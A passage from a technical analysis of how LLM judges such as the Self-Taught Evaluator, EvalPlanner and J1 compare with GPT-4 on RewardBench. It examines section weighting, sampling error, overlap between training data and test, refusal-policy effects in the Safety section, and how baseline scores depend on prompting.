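One Chat item counts as much as five or six code items. This weighting favors the Self-Taught Evaluator, which is ahead of GPT-4 in the three smaller sections but behind it in Reasoning, which has nearly half the items.

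If the section scores are weighted by the number of items instead, the result is a tie:

- Self-Taught Evaluator: (358 × 96.6 + 456 × 84.2 + 740 × 91.5 + 1,431 × 81.0) / 2,985 = 86.0
- GPT-4: (358 × 95.3 + 456 × 74.3 + 740 × 87.2 + 1,431 × 86.9) / 2,985 = 86.1

These two figures are approximate because the Reasoning score gives mathematics extra weight, so it is not the share of Reasoning items that a judge got right. This weighting can be undone for GPT-4, because Lambert and colleagues report its scores on mathematics (76.3) and on code in six programming languages (97.6 on average). Counting every item once raises GPT-4's Reasoning accuracy from 86.9 to 90.9 and its total from 86.1 to 88.0.

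Wang and colleagues don't report separate mathematics and code scores for their judge, so its exact total is unknown. If it was equally good at both, its total would stay at 86.0, clearly below GPT-4's 88.0, but that seems unlikely because the seed model scored 24.7 points higher on code than on mathematics. If that difference was the same after training, the judge's total would be 88.2, slightly above GPT-4's. The two totals would be equal if the difference was about 22.5 points. The best estimate is therefore again a near tie, though with more uncertainty than the first version suggests.

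There is no single correct weighting. The number of items in each section mostly reflects the size of the datasets the benchmark's builders drew on, and code would dominate a plain count because it makes up a third of the items. Lambert and colleagues averaged the section scores to balance different abilities. But equal weights are also a judgment about what matters, and any particular user is unlikely to need the four abilities equally.

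*HelpSteer2* argues for giving Chat Hard more weight. Developers who use preferences to train a model usually start from one that is already good, so they need a judge that can tell a good answer from an excellent one, and the paper considers Chat Hard the closest test of that. A developer who accepts this argument should care more about the Chat Hard scores, 84.2 for the trained judge and 74.3 for GPT-4, than about either total. Someone who wants a judge for mathematics and code should favor GPT-4. Its total matches the trained judge's when Reasoning gets about 47% of the weight and the other three sections split the rest equally.

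### How much of a difference could be chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of the comparisons a judge might face, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. Lambert and colleagues publish no error bars. In their paper's checklist, they mark the question about error bars "N/A" and explain that a model's scores should vary little when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, is zero. Wang and colleagues did use a temperature of zero for their main RewardBench score, but this only limits how much the score changes when the same judge sees the same items again, not how much it would change with different items.

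The section scores are enough for a rough estimate. For a section with n items and accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). For the Self-Taught Evaluator, that comes to 1.0 points in Chat, 1.7 in Chat Hard, 1.0 in Safety and 1.0 in Reasoning. Because the total is the average of four separate sections, its standard error is:

√(1.0² + 1.7² + 1.0² + 1.0²) / 4 ≈ 0.6 points

About half of the variance comes from Chat Hard, where the judge also has its largest lead over GPT-4. The variance estimate is slightly too low because the code items are 164 programming problems repeated in six languages, and a judge that misses a bug in one language may well miss it in the others.

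GPT-4's total has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the two judges' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their totals would be √(0.6² + 0.7²), or about 0.9. A difference between two totals in this range would then have to exceed roughly 1.8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

| Self-Taught Evaluator (88.3) compared with | Difference in points | Larger than 1.8? |
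|---|---|---|
| Its seed | +12.3 | Yes |
| Judge trained on HelpSteer2, first round | +2.7 | Yes |
| GPT-4 (0125 version) | +2.4 | Yes |
| Judge trained on HelpSteer2, best round | +1.3 | No |
| Its own fourth round | +0.6 | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.2 | No |
| Itself with majority voting | −0.4 | No |
| NVIDIA's scalar reward model | −0.5 | No |

The lead over GPT-4 is statistically significant, with a 95% range of about 0.6 to 4.2 points. The judge is probably better on items like these when the sections count equally, but its lead could be anything from trivial to substantial. The uncorrected lead of 4.0 points would have looked far more secure because it is more than four standard errors above zero. EvalPlanner and J1 lead GPT-4o by far more than chance could explain, but the 0.6-point gap between them could be due to chance.

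Sampling error does not include variation between training runs or the effect of the order in which the judge sees the two answers, which moved this judge's total by as much as 0.6 points across five random shuffles. It also cannot explain why Saha and colleagues list the Self-Taught Evaluator at 90.0, since both papers used the same items. The checkpoint or the test procedure must have differed.

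### Why a paired test would be better

The 1.8-point threshold is calculated as if the two judges had taken separate tests, but they judged the same items. When one judge gets an item wrong, the other is more likely to get it wrong too, as Hossain and colleagues found for leading judges. A paired test uses only the items on which exactly one judge is right, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't show which judge is better.

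On Chat Hard, the standard error of the gap depends heavily on how many misses the two judges share. The Self-Taught Evaluator gets about 384 of the 456 items right and GPT-4 about 339, so they miss 72 and 117. If their errors were independent, they would share about 18 misses. That would leave about 99 items that only the Self-Taught Evaluator gets right and 54 that only GPT-4 gets right, giving the 9.9-point lead a standard error of 2.7 points. If they shared 50 misses instead, those counts would fall to 67 and 22, and the standard error would fall to 2.0 points with both accuracies unchanged.

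To apply this to the whole benchmark, a researcher would score each item +1 if only the first judge is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. Averaging these scores within each section and combining the averages with the usual weights gives the difference between the two judges' totals. The spread of the scores gives the standard error of that difference. Anyone with the item-level verdicts could also recompute the lead under different weights.

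A paired test would be particularly useful for comparing successive versions of one judge, such as the fourth and fifth rounds of training. Two such versions probably agree on most items, so the test might detect a real improvement of 0.6 points that falls below the unpaired threshold. The test needs item-level results, because published section accuracies don't show which items each judge got wrong. Lambert and colleagues released item-level results from their evaluations, and developers who claim a lead of two or three points over GPT-4 could do the same.

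## Which sections of RewardBench the gain comes from

Two of RewardBench's four sections, Chat Hard and Safety, account for about 97% of the Self-Taught Evaluator's gain over its seed model. The evaluator's lead over GPT-4 comes entirely from Chat Hard. Across the other three sections, the evaluator averages 89.7 and GPT-4 averages 89.8.

| Section | Seed | Self-Taught Evaluator | Change | Share of the total gain | Lead over GPT-4 |
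|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | −1.0 | −2% | +1.3 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | +25.3 | 52% | +9.9 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | +22.3 | 45% | +4.3 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | +2.5 | 5% | −5.9 |

Most of the Safety gain came in the first round of training, while more than half of the Chat Hard gain came later. In the first round, Safety rose by 16.5 points and Chat Hard by 10.1. Over the next four rounds, Safety rose by only 5.8 more points and Chat Hard by another 15.2, while Chat and Reasoning each fell by a little under two points. Safety and Chat Hard may therefore have improved for different reasons.

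Chat had almost no room for improvement. Most of its pairs compare an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and the rest are pairs of MT-Bench answers with ratings far apart. The seed model already got all but about nine of the 358 pairs right, and the drop of 1.0 point amounts to fewer than four pairs.

### What Chat Hard contains

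*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that test whether a judge prefers an answer that follows the instruction over one that only looks good. Chat Hard contains all of these pairs and 37 from MT-Bench. The table gives the subset scores that Lambert and colleagues published for the seed model and GPT-4.

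| Subset | Pairs | Where the worse answer comes from | Seed | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | An answer rated slightly lower | 81.1 | 83.8 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | Existing preference data, filtered by hand | 83.0 | 91.0 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | An answer to a similar prompt from the same dataset | 32.5 | 56.7 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | An answer to a similar prompt that GPT-4 wrote | 57.6 | 70.7 |
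| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, asked for an unhelpful answer | 71.3 | 87.2 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | Zeng and colleagues' own construction | 55.4 | 76.1 |

Neighbor and GPTInst make up 226 of the 456 pairs, about half the section. To build a Neighbor pair, Zeng and colleagues took a prompt and searched the same dataset for the most similar one that still differed enough in meaning. The better answer came from a weak model, usually a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, responding to the original prompt. The worse answer was the dataset's own answer to the similar prompt, written by a stronger model or a person. For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the similar prompt and ChatGPT answered it.

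They then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders, dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right, and checked the remaining pairs by hand. On a sample of 80 LLMBar pairs, two experts agreed 94% of the time, so most of these pairs have a clear right answer.

The seed model's 32.5% on Neighbor is well below the 50% expected from guessing. It usually chose the more polished answer, even though that answer was written for a different prompt.

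However, a high score on Neighbor doesn't require much understanding. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with only half a billion parameters, scores 75.4% on it in Lambert and colleagues' results, far above GPT-4. It also scores 35.5% on Chat, which suggests that it tends to favor the weaker model's answer whatever the question. That tendency can't explain the Self-Taught Evaluator's gain, because the Self-Taught Evaluator scores 96.6% on Chat.

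### How closely the training pairs resemble the test

In the Self-Taught Evaluator's training data, the worse answer is a good answer to a rewritten version of the prompt. LLMBar's GPTInst subset was built in almost the same way, but with GPT-4 and ChatGPT instead of Mixtral. "Self-Taught Evaluators" cites LLMBar as an earlier use of synthetic data in evaluation.

The training pairs only partly resemble LLMBar's. One model writes both answers, so the worse one has no built-in advantage in polish. The pairs also were not adversarially filtered or checked by hand. LLMBar is therefore the harder version of the task, and a judge can't do well on it just by recognizing Mixtral's style.

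At least about half of the Chat Hard gain must come from Neighbor and GPTInst, the two subsets that resemble the training data. The seed gets about 269 of the 456 pairs right and the trained judge about 384, a gain of 115. The seed misses only 58 pairs outside those two subsets, so even a perfect score there would leave 57 of the 115 unaccounted for. This doesn't show that the resemblance caused the gain, because the two subsets also had the most room for improvement.

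### Whether the resemblance explains the gain

The best evidence that the Chat Hard gain comes from rewriting prompts is that a judge trained on rewritten prompts scored 3.1 points higher overall than one trained on bad answers written on request. Because the overall score averages four sections, that difference would be 12.4 points if it all came from one section. The main run's first-round judge, trained on rewritten reasoning prompts, scored 69.0 on Chat Hard. Subtracting 12.4 gives 56.6, close to the seed model's 58.9. This is what we would expect if bad answers written on request taught the judge nothing about Chat Hard but worked as well as rewritten prompts in the other sections.

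This is only a possibility without section scores for the judge trained on those answers. The bad answers may also have been too easy. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful, most of the results were either correct or obviously wrong. A judge would learn little about difficult comparisons from pairs like that.

Wang and colleagues also trained judges on other data. All the judges in this table had one round of training from the same seed.

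| Training pairs | Why one answer counts as worse | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | – | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| WildChat reasoning prompts | It answers a rewritten prompt | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| WildChat coding prompts | It answers a rewritten prompt | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | It reaches a wrong result | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
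| Anthropic's harmlessness data | A person preferred the other | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | People rated it lower | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

The coding prompts were rewritten in the same way as the reasoning prompts, but training on them did not improve the Chat Hard score, so rewriting alone is not enough. The resemblance argument could still hold, because LLMBar's prompts are mostly general instructions. The coding pairs resemble LLMBar's pairs in how the worse answer arises but not in subject, and the judge may need both kinds of resemblance to improve.

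The HelpSteer2 results are stronger evidence against the argument. The worse answers in HelpSteer2 are ordinary answers that people rated lower, but training on it raised the Chat Hard score to 70.0 in the first round, almost the same as training on the reasoning prompts did. After four rounds, the judge trained on HelpSteer2 scored 77.2 and the one trained on synthetic pairs scored 80.3. So most of the improvement could come from data that doesn't especially resemble LLMBar.

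EvalPlanner's results support the same conclusion. In Saha and colleagues' smaller experiments, training on WildChat pairs alone, which use rewritten prompts, raised the Chat Hard score from the seed model's 70.2 to 82.9. Training on MATH pairs alone raised it to 79.8, about three-quarters of that gain, even though the worse answers in those pairs are wrong solutions to the right problem. GSM8K had no such effect on the Self-Taught Evaluator, perhaps because EvalPlanner also learns from wrong judgments.

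The rewritten prompts score 3.1 points higher in both comparisons. The difference may come from their resemblance to the test, or it may be noise. When Wang and colleagues mixed synthetic and HelpSteer2 pairs in various proportions, Chat Hard scores ranged from 68.1 to 72.6 with no clear pattern. The resemblance probably helped a little but is unlikely to explain most of a 25-point gain.

Scores on the separate subsets would largely settle the question. Suppose that training only taught the judge to notice answers to a different prompt. All 115 extra correct verdicts would then be in Neighbor and GPTInst. If training instead improved judgment in general, it might have removed the same share of the seed's errors, about 62%, from every subset. The two cases predict very different scores:

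| | Neighbor and GPTInst | The other four subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 86% |
| Trained judge, if it only learned to spot answers to another prompt | 94% | 75% |
| Trained judge, if it improved equally everywhere | 78% | 90% |

GPTOut would be especially informative, because its worse answers address the right prompt but are unhelpful or wrong. Wang and colleagues report only the section total, so a developer with the trained judge would need to rerun it and save the verdicts. A better training experiment would use the same reasoning prompts but a different kind of equally subtle fault, such as one false statement in an otherwise good answer. RewardBench 2's Focus domain, which tests whether answers stay on topic, could show whether the skill carries over to new pairs.

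Answering a slightly different question is a real fault, but two competent models given the same prompt will usually both answer the question asked. The Self-Taught Evaluator's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by only about one point, which suggests that its Chat Hard gain helps much less with choosing between two relevant answers.

### Safety measures agreement with a refusal policy

The better answer is a refusal in four of the five Safety subsets and a helpful reply in the fifth, where the requests only sound dangerous. XSTest and Do-Not-Answer are existing sets of prompts for testing refusals.

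| Subset | Pairs | Better answer | Seed | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal | 64.0 | 83.0 |
| Refusals, offensive requests | 100 | Refusal | 66.5 | 97.0 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Refusal | 67.9 | 93.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Refusal | 45.6 | 61.0 |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | Helpful reply | 97.2 | 96.4 |

The seed model was already as good as GPT-4 at choosing the helpful reply when a request was harmless. That subset can account for at most about half a point of the 22.3-point gain, so almost all of the gain comes from choosing refusals more often.

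The published averages also seem to contain an error. They match the subset scores only if the two XSTest counts are swapped, with 250 pairs for "should refuse" and 154 for "should respond". With the counts in the table, the seed's Safety score would be 73.0 instead of 69.2, while GPT-4's would rise only from 87.2 to 87.6. If the trained judge does equally well on both XSTest subsets, its corrected Safety gain is 18.5 points, which lowers its total gain by about one point.

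The swap also increases how much a judge gains by preferring refusals. Under the published weights, a judge that always chose the refusal would score 79.2 on Safety, ten points above the seed. In Lambert and colleagues' results, the reward model beaver-7b-v1.0-cost comes close to doing this. It scores at least 99% on three of the refusal subsets and only 35.2% on harmless requests, but its Safety score is still 81.8.

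The Self-Taught Evaluator's Safety score of 91.5 is too high for a judge that always chooses refusals. But a judge could reach it with as little as 59% on the harmless requests if it got every other pair right. A developer who wants to use the judge to train a chatbot should ask for its score on the harmless requests, since a judge that rewards needless refusals would produce a chatbot that refuses too much.

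Even a high score on every Safety subset would only show that a judge agrees with one set of decisions about what a model should refuse. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 have similar Safety scores, 89.1 and 87.2, but differ on individual subsets. Claude agrees with 75.0% of the Do-Not-Answer labels and GPT-4 with 61.0%. On harmless requests, Claude prefers the helpful reply 78.0% of the time and GPT-4 96.4%. Which is the better judge depends on the refusal policy a developer wants, so the 4.3-point lead over GPT-4 on Safety does not by itself show better judgment.

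### Why reasoning data might raise the Safety score

Wang and colleagues did not select any of the main run's prompts for safety, but the first round of training raised the Safety score by 16.5 points. Every other data source in their experiments raised it too. Mathematics problems can't have taught the judges what to refuse, yet GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, added 10.2 points, and MATH pairs alone raised EvalPlanner's Safety score from 82.8 to 90.1.

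One explanation is that the seed model already had a refusal policy but did not apply it when judging. The judging prompt lists helpfulness, depth and level of detail as criteria but doesn't mention harm, so a detailed answer to a dangerous request does well. Training may have made the judge consider more carefully what a good answer to the request would be.

EvalPlanner makes this step explicit. When it plans how to evaluate answers to a request for a discriminatory joke about disabled people, it lists respect and ethical guidelines among its criteria. It also drafts a polite refusal as the reference answer before it receives either of the answers it will judge.

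The seed model may also have failed to give usable verdicts on some pairs. It scored 66.5% on a subset of exactly 100 pairs, which is possible only if some pairs earned half credit. A model tuned for safety might decline to compare two offensive texts, and any practice at judging would reduce such failures. The published scores don't show how many pairs were affected.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's Safety score depends on the test setup. Wang and colleagues measured it at 76.3, while Saha and colleagues use the leaderboard figure of 82.8. These scores differ by 6.5 points before any judge training, compared with 0.8 points or less in each of the other sections. Part of the apparent Safety gain could therefore come from making the judge less sensitive to how the test is run.

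A third possibility is that the judge learned about refusals directly from the training pairs. WildChat contains real users' requests, probably including some that a model would refuse. In those pairs, the refusal would count as the better answer because it responds to the original prompt. This could contribute to the gain from WildChat, but not to the gains from mathematics.

### Reasoning improves when the training pairs contain errors

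The Reasoning section tests whether a judge can find mistakes. In its code pairs, the correct and faulty versions often differ by only one or two tokens. Each mathematics pair contains a reference solution and a model's incorrect one. The seed scored about 91% on code and 66% on mathematics, so most of the room for improvement was in mathematics.

The Self-Taught Evaluator trained on "reasoning" prompts but gained only 2.5 points on the Reasoning section, which could be chance. Its score peaked at 83.9 in the third round and then fell to 81.0. The gain was probably small because the worse answers in its training pairs usually contain sound reasoning about a different question. A judge can reject them by checking whether they answer the prompt, without checking each step.

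EvalPlanner's mathematics pairs do contain wrong solutions, and its final version gained 9.5 points on Reasoning. In the smaller experiment, 2,500 MATH pairs raised the Reasoning score from 86.0 to 93.4, while 2,500 WildChat pairs raised it only to 89.3. This is the clearest case of the training data determining which section improves. EvalPlanner fixed the first judge's largest weakness relative to GPT-4 by using problems with reference answers, which are not available in every field.

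### What a stronger seed changes

Saha and colleagues list a score of 90.0 for the Self-Taught Evaluator, but that score is for a later version built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a seed model that scored 84.0. The table compares this version's gains with those of the other judges.

| Judge | Seed | Total | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | Llama-3-70B | +12.3 | −1.0 | +25.3 | +22.3 | +2.5 |
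| Self-Taught Evaluator, later version | Llama-3.1-70B | +6.0 | −0.3 | +14.9 | +6.8 | +2.4 |
| EvalPlanner | Llama-3.1-70B | +9.9 | +0.3 | +19.2 | +10.2 | +9.5 |
| EvalPlanner | Llama-3.3-70B | +8.4 | +0.8 | +12.1 | +14.1 | +6.5 |
| J1 | Llama-3.3-70B | +7.9 | −0.8 | +12.7 | +14.3 | +5.3 |
| EvalPlanner, small | Llama-3.1-8B | +13.5 | −7.2 | +37.9 | +19.0 | +4.6 |
| J1, small | Llama-3.1-8B | +16.2 | +0.2 | +34.2 | +21.2 | +9.2 |

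With the stronger seed, the Self-Taught Evaluator's gain is half as large, but its final scores hardly change on Chat Hard (85.1 instead of 84.2) and Safety (89.6 instead of 91.5). Its final Reasoning score rises from 81.0 to 88.4. The stronger seed already scored 7.5 points higher than the old one on that section, which accounts for the whole difference.

The later version therefore overtakes GPT-4 on Reasoning, 88.4 to 86.9, mainly because Meta had released a better base model. This explanation assumes the training recipe stayed the same, which Saha and colleagues do not state.

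A large gain can thus partly reflect a weak starting point. EvalPlanner's two large versions also finish within 1.3 points of each other in every section, although their seed models differ by 7.2 points on Chat Hard and 5.2 on Safety. A comparison of training methods should therefore include final scores as well as gains.

The small EvalPlanner gained 37.9 points on Chat Hard but lost 7.2 on Chat, where the stronger model's answer is nearly always right. Training on these pairs may have made it reject polished answers too often. The small J1 trained on the same kind of data without a loss on Chat, so such data doesn't always cause one.

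### Where J1 beats DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o

The appendix to Whitehouse and colleagues' paper gives section scores for the larger J1 and the models it competes with.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (seed) | 96.9 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 89.6 |
| J1 | 96.1 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.3 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 97.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.4 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 94.2 |
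| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 |

J1 leads R1 by 6.5 points on Chat Hard and 5.5 on Safety, and trails it by 2.5 on Reasoning. Its lead over o1-mini also comes almost entirely from Chat Hard and Safety. Its lead over GPT-4o is broader, at 14.0 points on Chat Hard, 8.3 on Reasoning and 3.8 on Safety. The seed already led GPT-4o by 3.0 on Reasoning, so training added the other 5.3.

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that R1 is better at judging tasks with verifiable answers, while J1 is better at "non-verifiable" ones such as those in Chat Hard and Safety. "Non-verifiable" doesn't describe Chat Hard very well. Many of its prompts are open-ended, but Zeng and colleagues chose the LLMBar pairs because one answer is objectively better, and removed those where the choice was a matter of taste. J1's lead on Chat Hard shows that it is better at detecting when an answer departs from the instruction,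 not that it is better at judging subjective questions. On a large set of real human preferences between chatbot answers, R1 leads by 68.0 to 66.3.

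## Which GPT-4 was used and how it was prompted

The RewardBench comparisons involve two versions of GPT-4, and in both cases the researchers copied GPT-4's score from published results instead of running it alongside their own judge. Unlike GPT-4, their judges had also been trained on the prompts they used for judging. With a better prompt, GPT-4 would probably score about the same as the Self-Taught Evaluator. EvalPlanner's lead over GPT-4o could be about one to seven points, depending on which GPT-4o score is right and how much help GPT-4o is given.

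### The versions and where their scores came from

OpenAI has released many models under the GPT-4 name. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) collected answers from 20 chatbots, five of which were versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and May 2024. The two versions used as reference judges on RewardBench are probably not among those five.

Wang and colleagues compared the Self-Taught Evaluator with GPT-4 0125, a January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. This preview scores 85.9 on RewardBench's four sections (the published 84.3 includes a fifth part). By the time their paper came out in August 2024, OpenAI had released the finished GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so the claim to outperform GPT-4 did not cover OpenAI's latest models at the time.

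Saha and colleagues compare EvalPlanner with "GPT-4o", which scores 86.7, but don't give the version. J1's detailed results repeat the same four section scores. Liu and colleagues report an identical Chat Hard score, 76.1, for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so Saha and colleagues probably used that version. The two reference scores differ by 0.8 points, and changing the prompt can make a bigger difference than that.

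Copying scores is common practice and saves money, but it means the two judges may have been tested under different conditions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose Safety score varied so much with the setup, got a total of 82.2 when Wang and colleagues ran it and 84.0 in the published results that Saha and colleagues copied. If Wang and colleagues' setup was stricter than the leaderboard's, copying GPT-4's score may have made their judge's lead look smaller than it was.

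Wang and colleagues do not mark GPT-4's MT-Bench score as copied. If they ran both judges themselves, the near tie on MT-Bench is their most direct comparison of the two.

### What a shared prompt leaves unequal

The Self-Taught Evaluator and EvalPlanner use the standard judging prompt from MT-Bench, which RewardBench also uses, so GPT-4 probably received nearly the same prompt. But every example in the Self-Taught Evaluator's training data paired that prompt with a correct judgment for the model to imitate, while GPT-4 had only the instructions.

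Such practice can teach a model to finish with a verdict that the scoring program can read. The half points in the seed model's subset scores suggest that it sometimes failed to do so. They appear in five of its 11 scores on the Chat Hard and Safety subsets and in none of GPT-4's, so this was probably a small problem for the seed model and hardly one at all for GPT-4. Two half points in the same subset would add up to a whole point and not show in the score, but that is unlikely to have happened often.

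Training can also teach a model how to weigh the criteria. The prompt lists them but doesn't cover what to do when a detailed, well-written answer slightly misses the instruction. The Self-Taught Evaluator is trained on pairs in which the answer to a rewritten prompt is always labeled worse, so it can learn that such an answer should lose, while GPT-4 has to infer this from the prompt's wording.

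The third difference is how the judges reason. The prompt calls for "a short explanation", which makes GPT-4 less likely to work through the problem. EvalPlanner receives the same instruction but still plans and reasons at length because it was trained to.

Instead of the MT-Bench prompt, Whitehouse and colleagues gave J1 a prompt modeled on DeepSeek-R1's that asks for thinking before the verdict. They also trained a second version of the small J1 with a prompt that asks it to make a plan and then carry it out. The two versions scored 85.7 and 85.8 on RewardBench. This suggests that the choice of prompt matters little once a judge has trained on it, but the choice may still matter for a model without that training, such as GPT-4. It would be useful to give a trained judge a prompt it has never seen and measure how far its score falls.

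### Letting GPT-4 write an answer first

GPT-4 judges much better on LLMBar when it has a reference answer to compare against. LLMBar supplies 419 of Chat Hard's 456 pairs. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of producing a reference answer with GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which needs a person to write anything. In the simpler method, the model answers the user's question before it judges. In the paper's own method, the model picks one of the two answers at random, improves it using the other as a guide, and then judges both against the improved version.

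| What GPT-4 Turbo had to work with | LLMBar | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers | 72.6 | 81.2 | 70.9 |
| The two answers, with a majority vote over three judgments | 74.9 | 81.2 | 71.9 |
| The two answers and its own answer | 79.9 | 81.5 | 67.7 |
| The two answers and an improved version of one | 79.0 | 83.0 | 72.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo's LLMBar score rose by 7.3 points when it wrote its own answer before judging. Making three judgments without this step used more computation but raised the score by only 2.3 points, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

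This matters for the Self-Taught Evaluator because its lead over GPT-4 comes entirely from Chat Hard. A gain of 7.3 points on LLMBar means about 31 more pairs judged correctly. If GPT-4 0125 gained that many pairs, its Chat Hard score would rise from 74.3 to about 81, and its RewardBench total would rise by 1.7 points. The Self-Taught Evaluator's lead would shrink from 2.4 points to 0.7, which could easily be chance. This estimate assumes that the older version of GPT-4 benefits equally and that the other sections stay the same. The Self-Taught Evaluator might also improve with a reference answer, so a fair test would give one to both judges.

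The same change made GPT-4 Turbo worse on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended prompts on which four people compared each pair of answers. Many different answers to such prompts can be good, and a judge that is shown one answer may mark down others for differing from it. Zhang and colleagues designed their revision method to avoid this, and it raised the AlpacaFarm score by 2.0 points.

Criteria seem to help GPT-4 less than a reference answer does. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles for each Chat Hard pair before judging it, and its score fell from 76.1 to 75.9. The score reached 77.8 when they kept only principles that had led to the right verdict, but that filter uses the benchmark's labels, so 77.8 is not a fair baseline.

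A reference answer has an even larger effect on JudgeBench, where the pairs are harder. GPT-4o scored 50.3 with the plain prompt, no better than guessing, and 64.0 with an improved answer as the reference. Most of the gain came from knowledge questions, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 72.7%, and reasoning questions, where it rose from 49.0% to 66.3%. Its coding score fell slightly. For comparison, J1's training raised its seed model's JudgeBench score by 11.4 points, but J1's verdicts had to be correct in both orders to count, which may not be true of GPT-4o's.

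The plain GPT-4o score on JudgeBench looks suspiciously low as a baseline. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 61.7 with the same plain method. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote all the answers in this part of JudgeBench, including the wrong ones, and a model may fail to spot its own mistakes. A trained judge that beats GPT-4o on these pairs may do so partly because it didn't write the answers.

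### The higher GPT-4 scores in *RevisEval*

Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on RewardBench and list scores of 89.04 for GPT-4 Turbo and 91.96 for GPT-4o as plain judges, well above the 85.9 and 86.7 that the trained judges' papers imply. If those scores were comparable, GPT-4 Turbo would beat the Self-Taught Evaluator, and most of EvalPlanner's lead over GPT-4o would disappear.

The GPT-4 Turbo score of 89.04 is almost certainly in the wrong row. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo the same total and section scores, to two decimal places, with and without an improved reference answer. The Chat Hard score, 80.04% or 365 of 456 pairs, is too high for the plain judge. That judge's 72.6% on LLMBar is about 304 pairs, so getting all 37 other Chat Hard pairs right would bring it to only 341. With an improved reference answer, the judge gets about 331 LLMBar pairs right and would need 34 of the other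 37 to reach 365. The 89.04 therefore appears to be the score with the reference, and the plain score is missing.

The totals in this table also follow a different formula. They are close to the percentage of all pairs judged correctly, which does not give mathematics and code equal weight. GPT-4 0125 scores 88.0 by that measure, only about one point below 89.04.

The section scores allow a better comparison. GPT-4 Turbo with a reference answer averages 89.1 across the four sections. GPT-4 0125 averages 86.9 if its Reasoning score also counts every pair once. This 2.2-point difference nearly cancels the Self-Taught Evaluator's 2.4-point lead, which supports the estimate from LLMBar.

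The GPT-4o score is harder to explain. Its four section scores average 91.07, compared with 86.7 in Saha and colleagues' paper.

| GPT-4o on RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied by Saha and colleagues | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Run by Zhang and colleagues, plain | 98.6 | 79.2 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| Run by Zhang and colleagues, with an improved answer | 97.8 | 83.6 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 92.6 |

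Counting every Reasoning pair once can explain only part of the difference. Even if the GPT-4o in the first row got every code pair right, which would raise its plain count as far as possible, it would get only 88.9% of all pairs right, three points less than the 91.96% that Zhang and colleagues report. The prompt is an unlikely cause, because theirs is almost word for word the standard one. They may have used another version of GPT-4o, or their program may have handled the order of answers or unreadable verdicts differently.

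EvalPlanner's lead falls from 7.2 points to 2.8, and J1's from 6.6 to 2.2, when they are compared with the plain average of 91.1. With improved reference answers, GPT-4o comes within 1.3 points of EvalPlanner and 0.7 of J1, and differences that small could be due to chance. The true leads may be up to about a point larger, because counting every Reasoning pair once favors a model that is better at code than at mathematics, as GPT-4 0125 was.

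The trained judges probably beat a plain GPT-4o on RewardBench. But two published scores for that baseline differ by more than four points, and the size of the lead depends more on which score is used than on whether the judge is EvalPlanner or J1.

### A lead that the seed model already had

J1 also beats GPT-4o on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), Frick and colleagues' benchmark. About half of that lead existed before J1's training began.

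PPE has two parts. One contains votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other tests correctness using pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, that the same model gave to the same question. Whitehouse and colleagues average the scores from the two parts.

| Judge | Human preference | Correctness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
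| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, J1's seed | 65.9 | 65.7 | 65.8 |
| J1 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 69.6 |

J1 leads GPT-4o by 7.3 points. Its untrained seed already led by 3.5 points, so training added 3.8. The lead comes entirely from the correctness part, and J1 is slightly worse than GPT-4o at predicting what people prefer.

Differences in prompting may partly explain the seed's lead over GPT-4o. Whitehouse and colleagues took GPT-4o's scores from other papers but do not mark the seed's scores as copied, so they probably ran the seed themselves. Frick and colleagues tested several judges with two prompts, taken from the automatic chatbot benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and the choice of prompt made a large difference.

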